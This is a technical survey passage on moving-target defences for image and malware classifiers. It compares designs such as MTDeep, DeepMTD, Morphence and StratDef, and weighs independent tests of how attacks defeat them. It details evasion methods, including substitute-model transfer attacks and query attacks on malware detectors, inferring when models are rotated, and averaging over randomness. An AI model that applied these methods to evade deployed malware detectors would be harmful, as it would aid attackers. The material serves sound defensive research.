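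Suppose the service answers each query using A with probability q and B otherwise. Average accuracy is 10q + 70(1 − q) = 70 − 60q under attack a, and 80q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 60q under attack b. Raising q lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the guaranteed accuracy is highest where they are equal, at q = 5/12. Accuracy is then 45% under either attack. An even split would guarantee only 40%, because the attacker would choose attack a.

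Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other learns it before responding. The attacker knows the odds but can't predict each draw, as a defender should assume under Kerckhoffs's principle. Sailik Sengupta and two colleagues built a defence called MTDeep on this idea. According to *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021), it uses a Bayesian Stackelberg game to choose which of several neural networks classifies each input.

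"Bayesian" means that the defender doesn't know which type of player it will face, and weighs each type by its probability. This matters because most users aren't attackers. Suppose A is right about 95% of ordinary inputs and B about 85%. The 5/12 mixture gets about 89% right, nearly six percentage points less than A alone. If the defender cares only about average accuracy, the mixture is worthwhile only when attacks make up more than one-seventh of all inputs. Below that share, the defender should always use A and accept 10% accuracy under attack a. A defender who considers a missed attack much worse than an ordinary mistake would give attacks more weight and start mixing at a lower share of attacks.

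The advantage of mixing disappears if the attacker finds a third attack that cuts both models' accuracy to 15%. Every mixture of A and B then has 15% accuracy, and B alone would do just as well. Adjusting the odds of choosing each model can't help, so the defender needs models that don't share weaknesses.

MTDeep combines different network architectures to try to keep attacks from transferring among them. It assesses them with a measure called differential immunity, which is meant to capture how poorly attacks transfer. But the number of suitable architectures is limited. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, point out that MTDeep uses about three to six models and assumes that the attacker knows them all. They call this a weak form of moving-target defence because it relies entirely on the attacker not knowing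 which model is in use. They add that, with so few models, an attacker might be able to construct one example that fools them all.

### When a random mixture helps

The attacker in this game picks one method and applies it to every input. A more capable attacker with copies of the models can look for the best change to each input separately. Whether mixing still helps then depends on how the models' weaknesses overlap.

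With two models, A and B, pictures fall into five kinds. The table gives an invented example of the errors each kind contributes when the service uses A alone, uses B alone, or chooses between them by coin toss.

| What the attacker can do to the picture | Share of pictures | Errors with A | Errors with B | Errors with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool A but never B | 10% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
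| Fool B but never A | 20% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Fool either, but not with the same change | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Fool both with one change | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Fool neither | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 65% | 75% | 50% |

The coin toss beats both models because of the third row, where the attacker has to guess which model will answer and is wrong half the time. The result changes if the models are more alike. Suppose the attacker can now fool both models with a single change on 35% of all pictures, which moves those pictures from the third row to the fourth. A's error rate is still 65% and B's is still 75%, but the coin toss now has an error rate of 67.5%, which is worse than A alone. Testing each model separately would not reveal this difference.

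Let a be the share of pictures on which the attacker can fool only A, b the share on which they can fool only B, d the share in the third row, and c the share in the fourth. If the service uses A with probability q, its error rate is qa + (1 − q)b + max(q, 1 − q)d + c. The maximum appears because the attacker targets whichever model is more likely to answer. The error rate is linear in q on each side of q = ½, so the best choice is always A alone, B alone or a coin toss. The coin toss beats the better single model only if d is greater than the difference between a and b, which is also the difference between the two models' own error rates. A strong model and a much weaker one are therefore a poor pair unless d is large.

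When a system picks one of n models uniformly at random, the error rate for each picture is k/n, where k is the largest number of models that a single change to the picture can fool. Adding models helps only if k grows more slowly than n, so ten near-copies that share a weakness are no better than one model.

These figures are averages over single attempts. An attacker who can keep resubmitting a picture will eventually get a favourable coin toss, and so will succeed with every picture in the first four rows. Those pictures make up 85% of the total, compared with 65% for A alone.

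### Copies made on the device

Song and colleagues considered a manufacturer that installs the same image classifier in every car. An attacker can buy a car, extract the classifier, and spend as long as they like designing stickers that make it misread road signs. The proposed defence, called fMTD (for "fork moving target defence", and also known as DeepMTD), has each car make its own models after it leaves the factory:

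1. Take the factory model and add a random number to each weight. For a table of weights M, the number is drawn evenly from the range between w × min(M) and w × max(M), where w sets the strength of the disturbance.
2. Retrain the disturbed model on the original training data until its accuracy on separate test pictures has not improved for five passes through the data. Keep the best version.
3. Repeat this to make, say, 20 "fork" models.
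4. Run each new picture through the fork models. If they disagree by more than a set amount, treat the picture as a possible attack.
5. Use the most common answer, or ask the driver to identify the sign if the models disagree.

Perturbing the factory model and retraining it is faster than training a new model from scratch. Retraining took 11 to 18 passes through the data, depending on the dataset and on w, compared with 22 to 44 from scratch.

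The design relies on models disagreeing when an attack fools some of them. Song and colleagues tested this with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that produces an error. They built adversarial examples against a base model and ran them on 20 models they had trained separately. The models disagreed on 51% of the examples. The other 49% would have raised no alarm, but on 99.5% of those, every model gave the right answer.

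With 20 fork models and a suitable w, the majority answer was correct for 98% of adversarial examples based on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German road signs. Fork models did noticeably worse on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, although models trained from scratch stopped nearly all the attacks there. A fork model starts close to the factory model and seems to keep more of its weaknesses.

However, when any disagreement triggered an alarm, more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures did so. For road signs, Song and colleagues could stop nearly all attacks with a false-alarm rate of 4%, if the car asked the driver about every suspicious sign and the driver always identified it correctly. If one sign in 10,000 carried an attack, the driver would get about 400 false alarms for each real attack and would probably stop paying attention.

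The attack in these tests was fairly weak, for three reasons:

- Song and colleagues used the setting that gives the smallest change, to keep the attack hard to see. Such examples only just fool the model they were made for, so they are less likely to fool another. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, examples with larger changes fooled a new model more often.
- For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the targeted examples used in the main tests came from one starting picture for each of the ten classes. The attack then tried to turn each picture into each of the nine other classes, so the examples were not very varied.
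- The examples targeted the factory model alone. An attacker who knows the method and has the training data, as Song and colleagues assume, could make 20 fork models of their own and look for a change that fools most of them. The car's models would differ from these, but they would come from the same factory model by the same process.

Song and colleagues exclude attacks designed to beat the fork models from their threat model and leave them to future work. They call the fork models a "quasi-secret" because the attacker knows their starting point and how they are made.

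### A pool with a query budget

Amich and Eshete designed Morphence for a service that answers queries from strangers. Like fMTD, it makes variations on a base model, but it also trains some of them to resist attacks and throws the whole pool away after a set number of queries. With ten models in a pool, it works as follows:

1. Make ten copies of the base model and add random noise to their weights. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which usually gives small values and occasionally large ones.
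2. Retrain each copy on a different version of the training data, with the pictures shifted or rotated, for example. If a copy's accuracy doesn't recover, start it again with less noise.
3. Give some of the copies adversarial training. Amich and Eshete used five of the ten for MNIST, and eight or nine for CIFAR-10.
4. Send each query to all ten models and return the answer of the one that is most confident.
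5. When the pool reaches its query budget, replace it with another that is ready and waiting.

Step 4 is meant to provide the benefit of adversarial training without the usual loss of accuracy. Ideally, the ordinary models are most confident about ordinary pictures, and the adversarially trained models are most confident about altered ones.

Step 4, however, involves no random choice. Amich and Eshete say that randomness denies the attacker a stable target, but they use it only to make the pool. Until the pool changes, the same picture goes to the same model and gets the same answer, so the pool is as open to query attacks and reuse as a single fixed model.

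The defence therefore depends on how soon the pool changes. Let Tₙ be the time it takes to make a new pool, T_q the time it takes to answer a query, K the number of pools in stock, and Q the query budget. Amich and Eshete require K × Q × T_q to be greater than Tₙ so that the service never runs out of pools. The smallest suitable budget is about Tₙ/(K × T_q).

Suppose a new pool takes an hour to make, a query takes 10 milliseconds, and five pools are in stock. The budget is then 72,000 queries, which would last 12 minutes at full load. That is more than 70 times the 1,000 queries that NIST gives as a typical upper limit for recent attacks. At that rate, the service uses five pools in the hour it takes to make one, so the stock runs down. With one pool left, the budget rises to 360,000 queries. A stockpile allows rapid changes for a short time, but in the long run the service can't replace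 pools faster than it makes them.

Amich and Eshete set a budget of 1,000 queries per pool in their experiments, but they made all five pools in advance and used only 5,000 test images. With the same budget, a service receiving 100 queries a second would need a new pool every ten seconds. If each pool took an hour to make, the service would have to train 360 at once.

### What stopped the attacks on Morphence

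The table shows the accuracy that Amich and Eshete reported on CIFAR-10, using pools with nine adversarially trained models. FGSM is an attack that changes the image in a single step. SPSA is a query attack that estimates the model's gradient from its outputs. In the last two rows, the attacker first used a method called Copycat to train a substitute model on the target's outputs.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training alone | Morphence |
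|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.63% | 75.37% | 82.65% |
| FGSM | 19.98% | 36.62% | 38.78% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.25% | 1.34% | 40.91% |
| SPSA | 38.96% | 59.08% | 62.83% |
| Copycat, then FGSM | 16.95% | 39.26% | 40.81% |
| Copycat, then Carlini-Wagner | 51.36% | 54.72% | 55.03% |

Morphence's clearest benefit is on ordinary images, where it avoids most of the accuracy loss that adversarial training usually causes. The Carlini-Wagner comparison isn't fair, although Morphence's advantage there looks even larger. For this attack and FGSM, the attacker had full access to the base model but not to the models in the pool. Morphence therefore faced examples made for the base model, while the adversarially trained model's score of 1.34% suggests that it faced examples made specifically for it.

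Another of their experiments supports this explanation. With a pool of four models and no adversarial training, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was about 42% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on MNIST. Under FGSM, whose examples transfer more easily, the same kind of pool raised accuracy on MNIST only from 10% to about 18%. Accuracy was 71% when five of ten models were adversarially trained. Most of the protection seems to come from adversarial training when attacks transfer well, and from differences between the models when they don't.

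The Copycat rows are a better guide to the value of a pool, because in every column the attacker worked from the answers of the system under attack. Morphence outperformed adversarial training by 1.6 percentage points in one case and 0.3 in the other. On MNIST, the differences were 1.3 and 0.2 points.

Amich and Eshete also tested whether replacing the pool makes old adversarial examples useless. They ran the SPSA attack against the first pool, collected the examples that worked, and tried them on the four later pools. On MNIST, about 87% of the examples stopped working, but on CIFAR-10 only about 21% did. An attacker could therefore reuse nearly four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 examples without sending any new probing queries. The MNIST figure is based on few images, because SPSA fooled the system only about 2% of the time.

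This test also let the attacker query the first pool as many times as the attack required. The listed settings, 128 samples in each of ten rounds, imply about 1,280 queries per picture, which exceeds the budget of 1,000. The test therefore shows what happens to finished examples when the pool changes, but not how well a change interrupts an attack in progress.

### Sending suspicious pictures to stronger models

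Choosing the most confident model has a serious weakness, because a model can be very confident and wrong. An attacker only needs to make one model more confident in a wrong answer than the other nine are in their answers. With majority voting, the attacker would need to fool several models at once.

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) reports this problem under PGD, the repeated-step attack used in the tests of secret keys. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the altered pictures went to models without adversarial training, although the pool contained only one or two of them. Accuracy was about 10%, no better than with no defence, compared with 14% for adversarial training alone.

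They added a detector that screens each picture first. The detector learns what the training pictures have in common and scores each new picture by how far it is from them. Pictures with high scores go to the adversarially trained models and the rest to the ordinary ones. Within each group of models, the most confident one still answers.

The defender has to choose the score above which a picture is flagged as suspicious. Amich and colleagues set this threshold using the scores of ordinary pictures, at either the 95th percentile, which flags about 5% of those pictures, or the 90th, which flags about 10%. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

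| Attack | Morphence | Morphence-2.0, 95th percentile | Morphence-2.0, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.65% | 83.34% | 79.44% |
| FGSM | 38.78% | 46.82% | 46.82% |
| PGD | 10.28% | 28.19% | 52.04% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 40.91% | 45.08% | 44.67% |
| SPSA | 62.83% | 70.06% | 75.13% |

The lower threshold caught every PGD picture, compared with 44% for the higher one, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by nearly four percentage points. On MNIST, the detector separated ordinary pictures from FGSM and PGD pictures perfectly at both settings, and accuracy under PGD rose from 58% to 94%.

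These large improvements come from the detector, not from moving the target. The detector decides which models see a picture, and the published algorithm doesn't change it when the pool changes. An attacker could alter a picture so that its score stays just below the threshold and it goes to an ordinary model. Amich and colleagues didn't test such an attack. The detector also didn't help with the reuse problem, since the share of old examples that fail on a new pool is still 87% for MNIST and 21% for CIFAR-10.

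### How different the models are

All these designs are meant to produce models that fail in different ways. MTDeep changes the architecture, fMTD changes the starting weights, and Morphence changes the weights, the training images and the training method.

Amich and Eshete measured the result with an average transfer rate. For each ordered pair of models, they calculated what share of the adversarial examples that fooled the first also fooled the second, then averaged over all pairs. Suppose 50 examples fool model A, 25 fool model B and 20 fool both. The rate from A to B is 20/50 = 40%, the rate from B to A is 20/25 = 80%, and the average is 60%. A low rate means the models tend to fail on different examples.

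They used this measure to see how much the altered training pictures helped, leaving out adversarial training:

| Dataset and attack | Transfer rate with the same training pictures | Transfer rate with altered training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 88% | 80% |
| MNIST, SPSA | 52% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 95% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, SPSA | 84% | 78% |

Altering the pictures reduced transfer in every case, but on CIFAR-10 most adversarial examples still fooled both models in a pair. Adding more noise to the weights generally reduced transfer further. The defender can't keep adding noise, because beyond a certain point retraining no longer restores the model's accuracy.

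Adversarial training also reduced transfer, provided some models didn't receive it. In pools of four, the transfer rate was lowest with two adversarially trained models for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. It rose when all four were adversarially trained, because this made them more alike. The defender therefore faces a trade-off, since the most varied pool includes models that are easy to fool.

The average transfer rate is measured with examples made for one model and then tried on another, so it doesn't show how any design here would perform against an attacker who set out to fool several models at once. The coin-toss calculation depended on whether one change to a picture could fool both models. A low transfer rate doesn't show whether such a change exists, because an attack on A alone doesn't search for changes that also fool B. The defender has to test the models together, with an attack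 designed to fool as many of them as possible.

### Training time, memory and delay

A design that picks one model at random for each query, as MTDeep does, takes no longer to answer than a single model and only needs extra storage for the others. Designs that consult many models need more computation for every query, and designs that replace their models also have to keep training new ones.

Song and colleagues measured how long fMTD takes to make new models on two small embedded computers. The more powerful one, Nvidia's Jetson AGX Xavier, took about 45 minutes to make 20 fork models for road signs. The cheaper Jetson Nano took about 51 minutes to make 20 smaller models that recognise sign-language letters. Song and colleagues suggest that a car could do this while charging overnight, but it couldn't replace all 20 models every few minutes.

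On the Xavier, running 20 models one after another took 4.3 milliseconds per frame in batches of 20, or 86 milliseconds per batch. Collecting 20 frames from a camera that takes 120 a second adds 167 milliseconds. The total is about a quarter of a second, in which a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers about 7.6 metres. Most of that delay comes from waiting for the batch to fill, so smaller batches might be quicker overall, even though each frame would take longer to process. Running the models in parallel saved little time because they shared one chip.

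Song and colleagues saved more time by having the car start with three randomly chosen fork models and add others one at a time, stopping once enough of them agree. Even when the rule required complete agreement, ordinary road signs needed only 4.1 models on average, while adversarial examples needed 13.4. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, stopping early reduced the defence's success by about 2%.

Neither Song and colleagues nor Amich and Eshete report how much memory their models use, but the network designs allow an estimate. Song and colleagues' road-sign network has between about 1.2 and 2.4 million weights, depending on how it handles the edges of an image. At four bytes per weight, 20 copies would take roughly 90 to 200 megabytes, a very small share of the memory on a 16-gigabyte computer. The CIFAR-10 network in Morphence has about 5.9 million weights, so a pool of ten takes about 234 megabytes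 and five pools take about 1.2 gigabytes. These models are tiny by current standards, and 20 copies of a model with a billion weights would need 80 gigabytes.

Amich and Eshete also give no training times or response times for Morphence, even though the query budget depends on both. Training Morphence probably takes a lot of computation. The attack used for adversarial training takes up to 100 steps per picture, and each step needs about as much computation as training on that picture once. Preparing the altered pictures for one model could therefore take as much computation as 100 ordinary passes through the training data, or 900 passes for a CIFAR-10 pool with nine such models, before the adversarial training itself begins. Making 20 fork models for fMTD on the same dataset took about 260 passes with a moderate disturbance.

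To answer a query, Morphence has to run all ten models to find the most confident one. Morphence-2.0 can run the detector first and then only the group it selects. If nine of the ten models have had adversarial training, it runs the detector and one model for an ordinary picture, and the detector and nine models for a suspicious one.

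## Independent tests of model switching

MTDeep, fMTD and Morphence were each tested by their own developers, who also chose the attacks. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) was the first study to compare such designs under the same attacks. Its attacks easily evaded most of them, partly because the designs hardly changed the target.

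### The defences and the attackers

Rashid and Such built malware detectors that describe each program as a list of ones and zeros, recording whether it has each of thousands of features, such as a permission it requests or a system function it calls. They used two collections of Android apps, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. They tested four moving defences, with settings close to those their designers had suggested:

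- DeepMTD, the later name for fMTD, with 20 models that vote.
- Morphence, with a pool of four models, three of them adversarially trained, and a budget of 1,000 queries.
- MTDeep, with five neural networks.
- StratDef, which chooses one model for each query from a group of different types, using probabilities set by an optimiser. Rashid and Such designed this one themselves.

The tests included three static defences for comparison. One was a single adversarially trained network. The other two combined votes from the same models that StratDef used, one by majority and the other by veto, which flags a file if any model classifies it as malicious.

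The black-box attacker sees only the target's verdict on each file. The gray-box attacker also has the target's training data and knows which features it uses. Neither knows that the target switches between models. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works, and such an attacker might do better than these results suggest.

### How the attacks worked

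The transfer attack has five steps:

1. Train four substitute models of different types: a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. The gray-box attacker uses the target's own training data. The black-box attacker submits files to the target and trains the substitutes on its verdicts.
2. Alter the features of a malicious file until one substitute calls it innocent.
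3. Undo any alteration that would stop the malware working.
4. Check that the file still fools that substitute, and that it fools at least three of the four.
5. Submit the file to the target.

Step 4 is aimed at model switching. If a file fools several very different models, it matters less which one the target uses to answer. Simpler versions of the attack, which used only neural networks as substitutes and skipped this check, evaded detection about 50% of the time on the two Android datasets. The full version's evasion rate exceeded 65% against most defences.

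In the query attack, the attacker copies features from innocent files into a malicious one and submits it after each change until it passes as innocent. This requires no substitute models. The black-box attacker chooses features at random, and the gray-box attacker starts with those most common in innocent files.

The success rates for the transfer and query attacks have different denominators. For the transfer attack, Rashid and Such counted only files that had already fooled the substitutes. If an attacker starts with 230 malicious files, gets 50 past the substitutes, and then gets 48 of those past the target, the evasion rate is 48/50 = 96%, although only 21% of the original files got through. Query attacks have no such filter, so their rates presumably refer to all the malicious files.

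### How often they succeeded

The table shows the black-box results. Its transfer averages include the simpler versions of the attack, and its query averages include the static defences.

| | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack, average evasion | 56% | 12.9% | 50.3% |
| Transfer attack, highest evasion | 96.3% | 42.3% | 96.1% |
| Query attack, average evasion | 72% | 69% | 90.3% |
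| Query attack, highest evasion | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Average queries needed against most defences | Under 100 | Under 150 | Under 100 |

SLEIPNIR was harder to attack because its method of feature extraction let attackers add features to a Windows program but not remove any. With the Android apps, attackers could both add and remove many features.

The query counts matter most for rotation. At 150 queries per file, an attacker could finish six files before using up Morphence's budget of 1,000 queries. On AndroZoo, the transfer attack evaded most of the moving defences more than 80% of the time, using substitutes trained on the target's verdicts for only slightly more than 100 files. StratDef and the three defences that don't move had much lower evasion rates in that test.

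In transfer attacks on the defences that changed their behaviour most, substitutes trained on the target's verdicts often did better than substitutes trained on its data. Rashid and Such suggest that the verdicts captured how the target behaved, and that the larger training set may have made the other substitutes too specialised.

In query attacks, the gray-box attacker averaged 84.6% on DREBIN, 91% on SLEIPNIR and 79.6% on AndroZoo. Rashid and Such describe this as about 20% better than the black-box attacker. That fits the SLEIPNIR results but not those for AndroZoo, where the reported gray-box average was lower. The gray-box averages include runs with very low query limits, so they may not be directly comparable with the black-box averages.

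Rashid and Such also looked for universal changes, where the same alterations disguised more than one malicious file. These were much less effective, with average evasion rates of 20% on DREBIN, 4.7% on SLEIPNIR and 3.3% on AndroZoo, though the highest rate on DREBIN was 77%.

### Submitting the same file again

To measure the repeat evasion rate, Rashid and Such submitted each successful file 100 times. For DeepMTD, Morphence and MTDeep, the average was 100%, the same as for a single fixed model. StratDef was the only exception:

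| Attack on StratDef (black-box) | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 95% | 53% | 65.4% |
| Query | 100% | 53.9% | 53.5% |

The result for Morphence contradicts Amich and colleagues' claim, in their Morphence-2.0 paper, that repeated evasion seldom succeeds. But Morphence gives the same file the same answer until its pool of models changes, and 100 submissions usually fit within one pool's budget of 1,000 queries. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the file would fool the next pool.

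StratDef's lower evasion rates offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying, since a file that passes 53% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

### Why the targets stood still

MTDeep is supposed to choose among its models at random, but in these tests its optimiser always selected one network and used it for every query. That may have been the correct solution to its optimisation problem, if one network did best against every attack the optimiser considered.

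DeepMTD makes new models only when the system has been idle for a while, and Rashid and Such saw little sign that it was making them. The results may therefore be unfair to the design. In their review of the field, *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection*, Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews (2026) object that the 2023 paper doesn't make clear how often DeepMTD's models changed, if at all.

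Morphence did change its pool of models, but an attacker could work out when. Rashid and Such submitted one file about 10,000 times. The verdict differed from the usual one between about 3,000 and 5,000 queries, and again between 7,000 and 8,000. If verdicts change only when the pool does, the budget is at most 1,000 queries, the gap between the last two changes. It could be smaller, because two successive pools may give the same verdict, so Rashid and Such recommend repeating the test with another file. An attacker who knows the budget can finish a query attack, or collect all the verdicts needed to train substitute models, before the pool changes.

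This method works best on a quiet system. If other customers' queries also count towards the budget, the changes will seem to come at irregular intervals. Rashid and Such note that an attacker can look for a quiet period by timing the responses, since Morphence takes longer to answer when busy. But a service that checked for repeated submissions could easily notice one file being sent 10,000 times.

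Ryan and colleagues point out a different weakness in Morphence's budget. An attacker could flood the service with queries and use up the current pool before the next is ready. The service would then have to keep using the old models.

### Where the defences held

StratDef did best against transfer attacks. On AndroZoo the black-box attacker evaded it less than 1% of the time, and on SLEIPNIR the gray-box attacker didn't evade it at all. Black-box query attacks on DREBIN evaded it only about 20% of the time. Transfer attacks on SLEIPNIR evaded Morphence about 1% of the time on average, and Morphence did slightly better than the other moving defences when the attacker could send only a few queries. The gray-box query attack often evaded both defences.

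It isn't clear that switching explains StratDef's results. Ryan and colleagues found that when the defender expects strong and frequent attacks, StratDef in some configurations uses one model for 98.6% of queries and a single alternative for the rest. Rashid and Such also set StratDef up for a strong attacker. The 95% and 100% repeat evasion rates on DREBIN would fit a system that nearly always uses the same model, though the rates near 53% on SLEIPNIR suggest more switching between models there.

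The veto vote is a useful comparison because it uses StratDef's models without switching between them. It matched StratDef's 20% evasion rate under the black-box query attack on DREBIN, and the black-box transfer attack never evaded it on SLEIPNIR. A fixed rule that forces the attacker to fool every model can therefore be at least as hard to evade as one that switches between models.

Veto voting is prone to false positives because one mistaken model is enough to flag an innocent file. Rashid and Such found that it had a much higher false positive rate than most other defences. Morphence's rate was also raised, while StratDef had a better balance. Excluding adversarial files, Rashid and Such used equal numbers of innocent and malicious files in their tests, but DREBIN's full collection has 22 innocent apps for each malicious one. At that ratio, a 5% false positive rate would produce about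 one false alarm for every malicious app.

### What Rashid and Such recommend

They still consider moving-target defence promising for malware detection and make five recommendations:

- Avoid designs that behave as if they were fixed.
- Use different types of model, such as random forests and support vector machines, instead of several neural networks.
- Don't let users' queries alone determine when the system changes. Use time or chance instead.
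- Assume that attackers will discover settings such as the query budget.
- Watch for attacks in progress, for example by keeping a record of past queries and looking for suspicious sequences, and change the models in response.

Following the advice about timing would remove one way to manipulate the system, but changing models daily or hourly would still rarely interrupt an attack that takes only 100 queries. The last recommendation seems more useful against query attacks because it doesn't depend on replacing models faster than the attacker can learn.

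Rashid and Such altered lists of features and did not build working malware. They ruled out changes known to break a program, but call this a lower bound on preserving its function. Some permitted changes, such as rewriting an app's code to remove a feature, would take real effort. All three datasets in the study concern malware, so the percentages don't carry over to images or text. Rashid and Such also had an interest in StratDef, so the comparison is independent only for the other three designs.

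### Attacks that average over randomness

None of the attacks on the malware detectors calculated how the target's random choices would affect a file. An attacker with a copy of the models can do this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applied to randomised defences in 2018. That paper considers a classifier f that applies a random transformation t to each input x, perhaps rotating or blurring a picture. The attacker can't know which transformation will come next, so they look for a change that works well on average. The slope of the average is the average of the slopes:

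∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

The attacker can therefore draw some random transformations, calculate the slope for each, and follow the average. The same method works when the defender chooses randomly among models.

Suppose a service uses model A or B with equal probability. Brightening one pixel raises the score for the wrong answer by 3 in A and lowers it by 1 in B. An attacker who tests the change on one random draw will see the wrong direction half the time. The average effect is +1, so brightening the pixel helps the attack on average. Averaging 100 draws gives an estimate with a typical error of 0.2, which is small enough to reveal the right direction. An attacker who has copies of both models can calculate the average exactly, without sampling.

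A large number of random possibilities may therefore give little protection. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that attackers can often defeat an exponentially large set by finding an input that works for a moderate number of choices from it. It also suggests that people testing a randomised defence first fix the random choice and confirm that the attack succeeds. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty, and its failure doesn't show whether randomness helps.

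### Random changes to the input

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), a well-known defence that applies a random series of changes to each picture, such as blurring it, adding noise or altering its colours. Its designers had reported that it was 24 times as accurate under attack as earlier defences. Some of the changes have no usable slope, so the designers' attack relied on neural networks trained to imitate those changes.

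Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a set of pictures in ten classes. An attack using the imitation networks left accuracy at 52%. The imitations were so poor that the attack worked better when it ignored the transformations in calculating slopes, which left accuracy at 36%. Using exact slopes wherever possible lowered accuracy to 25%.

They then tried to build the strongest possible defence of this kind, using only transformations whose gradients can be computed exactly and an automatic search for the best settings. Under a standard EOT attack, it still classified 71% of Imagenette images correctly, down from 89% without an attack. This test alone was not enough to show that the defence worked.

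The attacker's slope estimates were still too noisy. The standard attack measures the error separately for each random draw and averages the resulting slopes. Sitawarin and colleagues instead averaged the model's raw scores first, then increased the gap between the highest wrong score and the right one. They also gave more weight to the parts of the network where slopes from different draws tended to agree, and combined each new slope with those from earlier steps. Together, these changes reduced accuracy to 6%.

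The table compares their defence with standard adversarial training. For the two randomised defences, the accuracy under attack comes from the improved attack.

| Defence | Imagenette, normal | Imagenette, under attack | CIFAR-10, normal | CIFAR-10, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 37% | 82% | 45% |
| Random transformations | 89% | 6% | 81% | 30% |
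| Both | 89% | 9% | 81% | 41% |

Randomisation did increase the computation the attack needed. Accuracy took more than 1,000 steps to level off, with ten random draws per step, so the attack ran the model more than 10,000 times for each batch of pictures. Someone with a copy of the model could manage this, but they would be conspicuous if they had to send every query to a live service.

### Random choice among models

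Averaging can also miss a weakness. Suppose a change raises the wrong answer's score by 2 in model A and lowers it by 2 in model B. The average effect is zero, so the attacker gets no direction to follow, although making either the change or its opposite might fool one of the models and succeed half the time.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, studied groups of models in which a randomly chosen model answers each query. Earlier tests had suggested that these groups were much more robust than a single adversarially trained model and needed little extra computing. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the usual attack, PGD adapted for randomness, can make such groups look more robust than they are. They designed an attack, ARC, that succeeds in cases where adapted PGD fails. Across several datasets and types of network, they found that the randomised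 groups were more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained models.

This finding challenges model switching more directly than the malware results do, because it doesn't depend on a broken optimiser or a slow schedule. A single good model was better even though the defence switched as intended.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested whether randomness was ever the source of a defence's strength. They took three defences that add random noise to a picture and made a version of each that used the same noise every time. Two of these fixed versions resisted attack about as well as the originals. One of the two defences was randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. With five or more copies, fixing the noise made almost no difference to the attack.

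The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind used to generate images. With random noise, it got 88% of pictures right under attack, compared with 67% with fixed noise. That loss of 21 percentage points is substantial, although Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the fixed version kept most of the protection. Alternating between two noise patterns brought accuracy back to 83%, and three patterns were as good as fully random noise. An attacker who knew the three patterns could average over them, so some of that gain may be due to a weak attack.

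Later work supports that suspicion. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports, from a more thorough evaluation, that earlier claims overestimated diffusion-based defences. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) explains why these defences are hard to test. Calculating an exact slope must account for every cleaning step, which uses a great deal of memory, so many evaluators used approximations. The paper proposes a way to calculate exact slopes with less memory, and tests each adversarial example repeatedly because one result may be luck.

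Lucas and colleagues conclude that when the attacker has a copy of the model, designers should avoid randomness where possible, because it helps attackers who keep trying and makes defences harder to evaluate. Rashid and Such instead recommend more dynamic behaviour because it makes an evasion less reliable. Which advice is better depends partly on how much harm a single successful evasion can do.

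### Newer designs and newer tests

The 2023 figures are out of date because they come from small detectors trained on software from 2018 or earlier, and newer designs change their models much faster. Ryan and colleagues criticise Rashid and Such for testing the original versions of these defences when improved ones existed. They distinguish "naive" designs, such as StratDef, which switch among models that never change, from "full" designs, which keep making new ones. Among 122 papers of interest, they found only four full designs: Morphence, DeepMTD, Sardino and MTDroid.

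Sardino, from the DeepMTD team, replaces models much faster than DeepMTD, which regenerated them so slowly that they were almost fixed. It feeds random numbers into small networks that produce each new model's weights directly, without retraining. According to Ryan and colleagues, this takes milliseconds, compared with about 45 minutes for DeepMTD, so a car can use a new set of models for every camera frame. That is fast enough to disrupt an attack that needs to query the same models twice. There is no time to check the new models, since testing 100 of them took 7.2 seconds, but a vote among 100 models was about as accurate on ordinary road signs as a good conventional classifier.

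Speed alone doesn't protect Sardino against averaging. All its models come from the same generator, so an attacker who extracts the generator from a car can produce as many models as they like and look for a change that fools most of them. Sardino's training included a second network that generated attacks, which may help, but an outside team would need to test it with an attack designed for the purpose.

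MTDroid, a 2024 design for detecting Android malware, trains models of seven types on different parts of the data and takes a majority vote. It makes new models after a series of queries or too many failures. Ryan and colleagues ask how a live system would count its failures, since it doesn't notice the malware that gets through. They reviewed Sardino and MTDroid on paper and didn't attack either.

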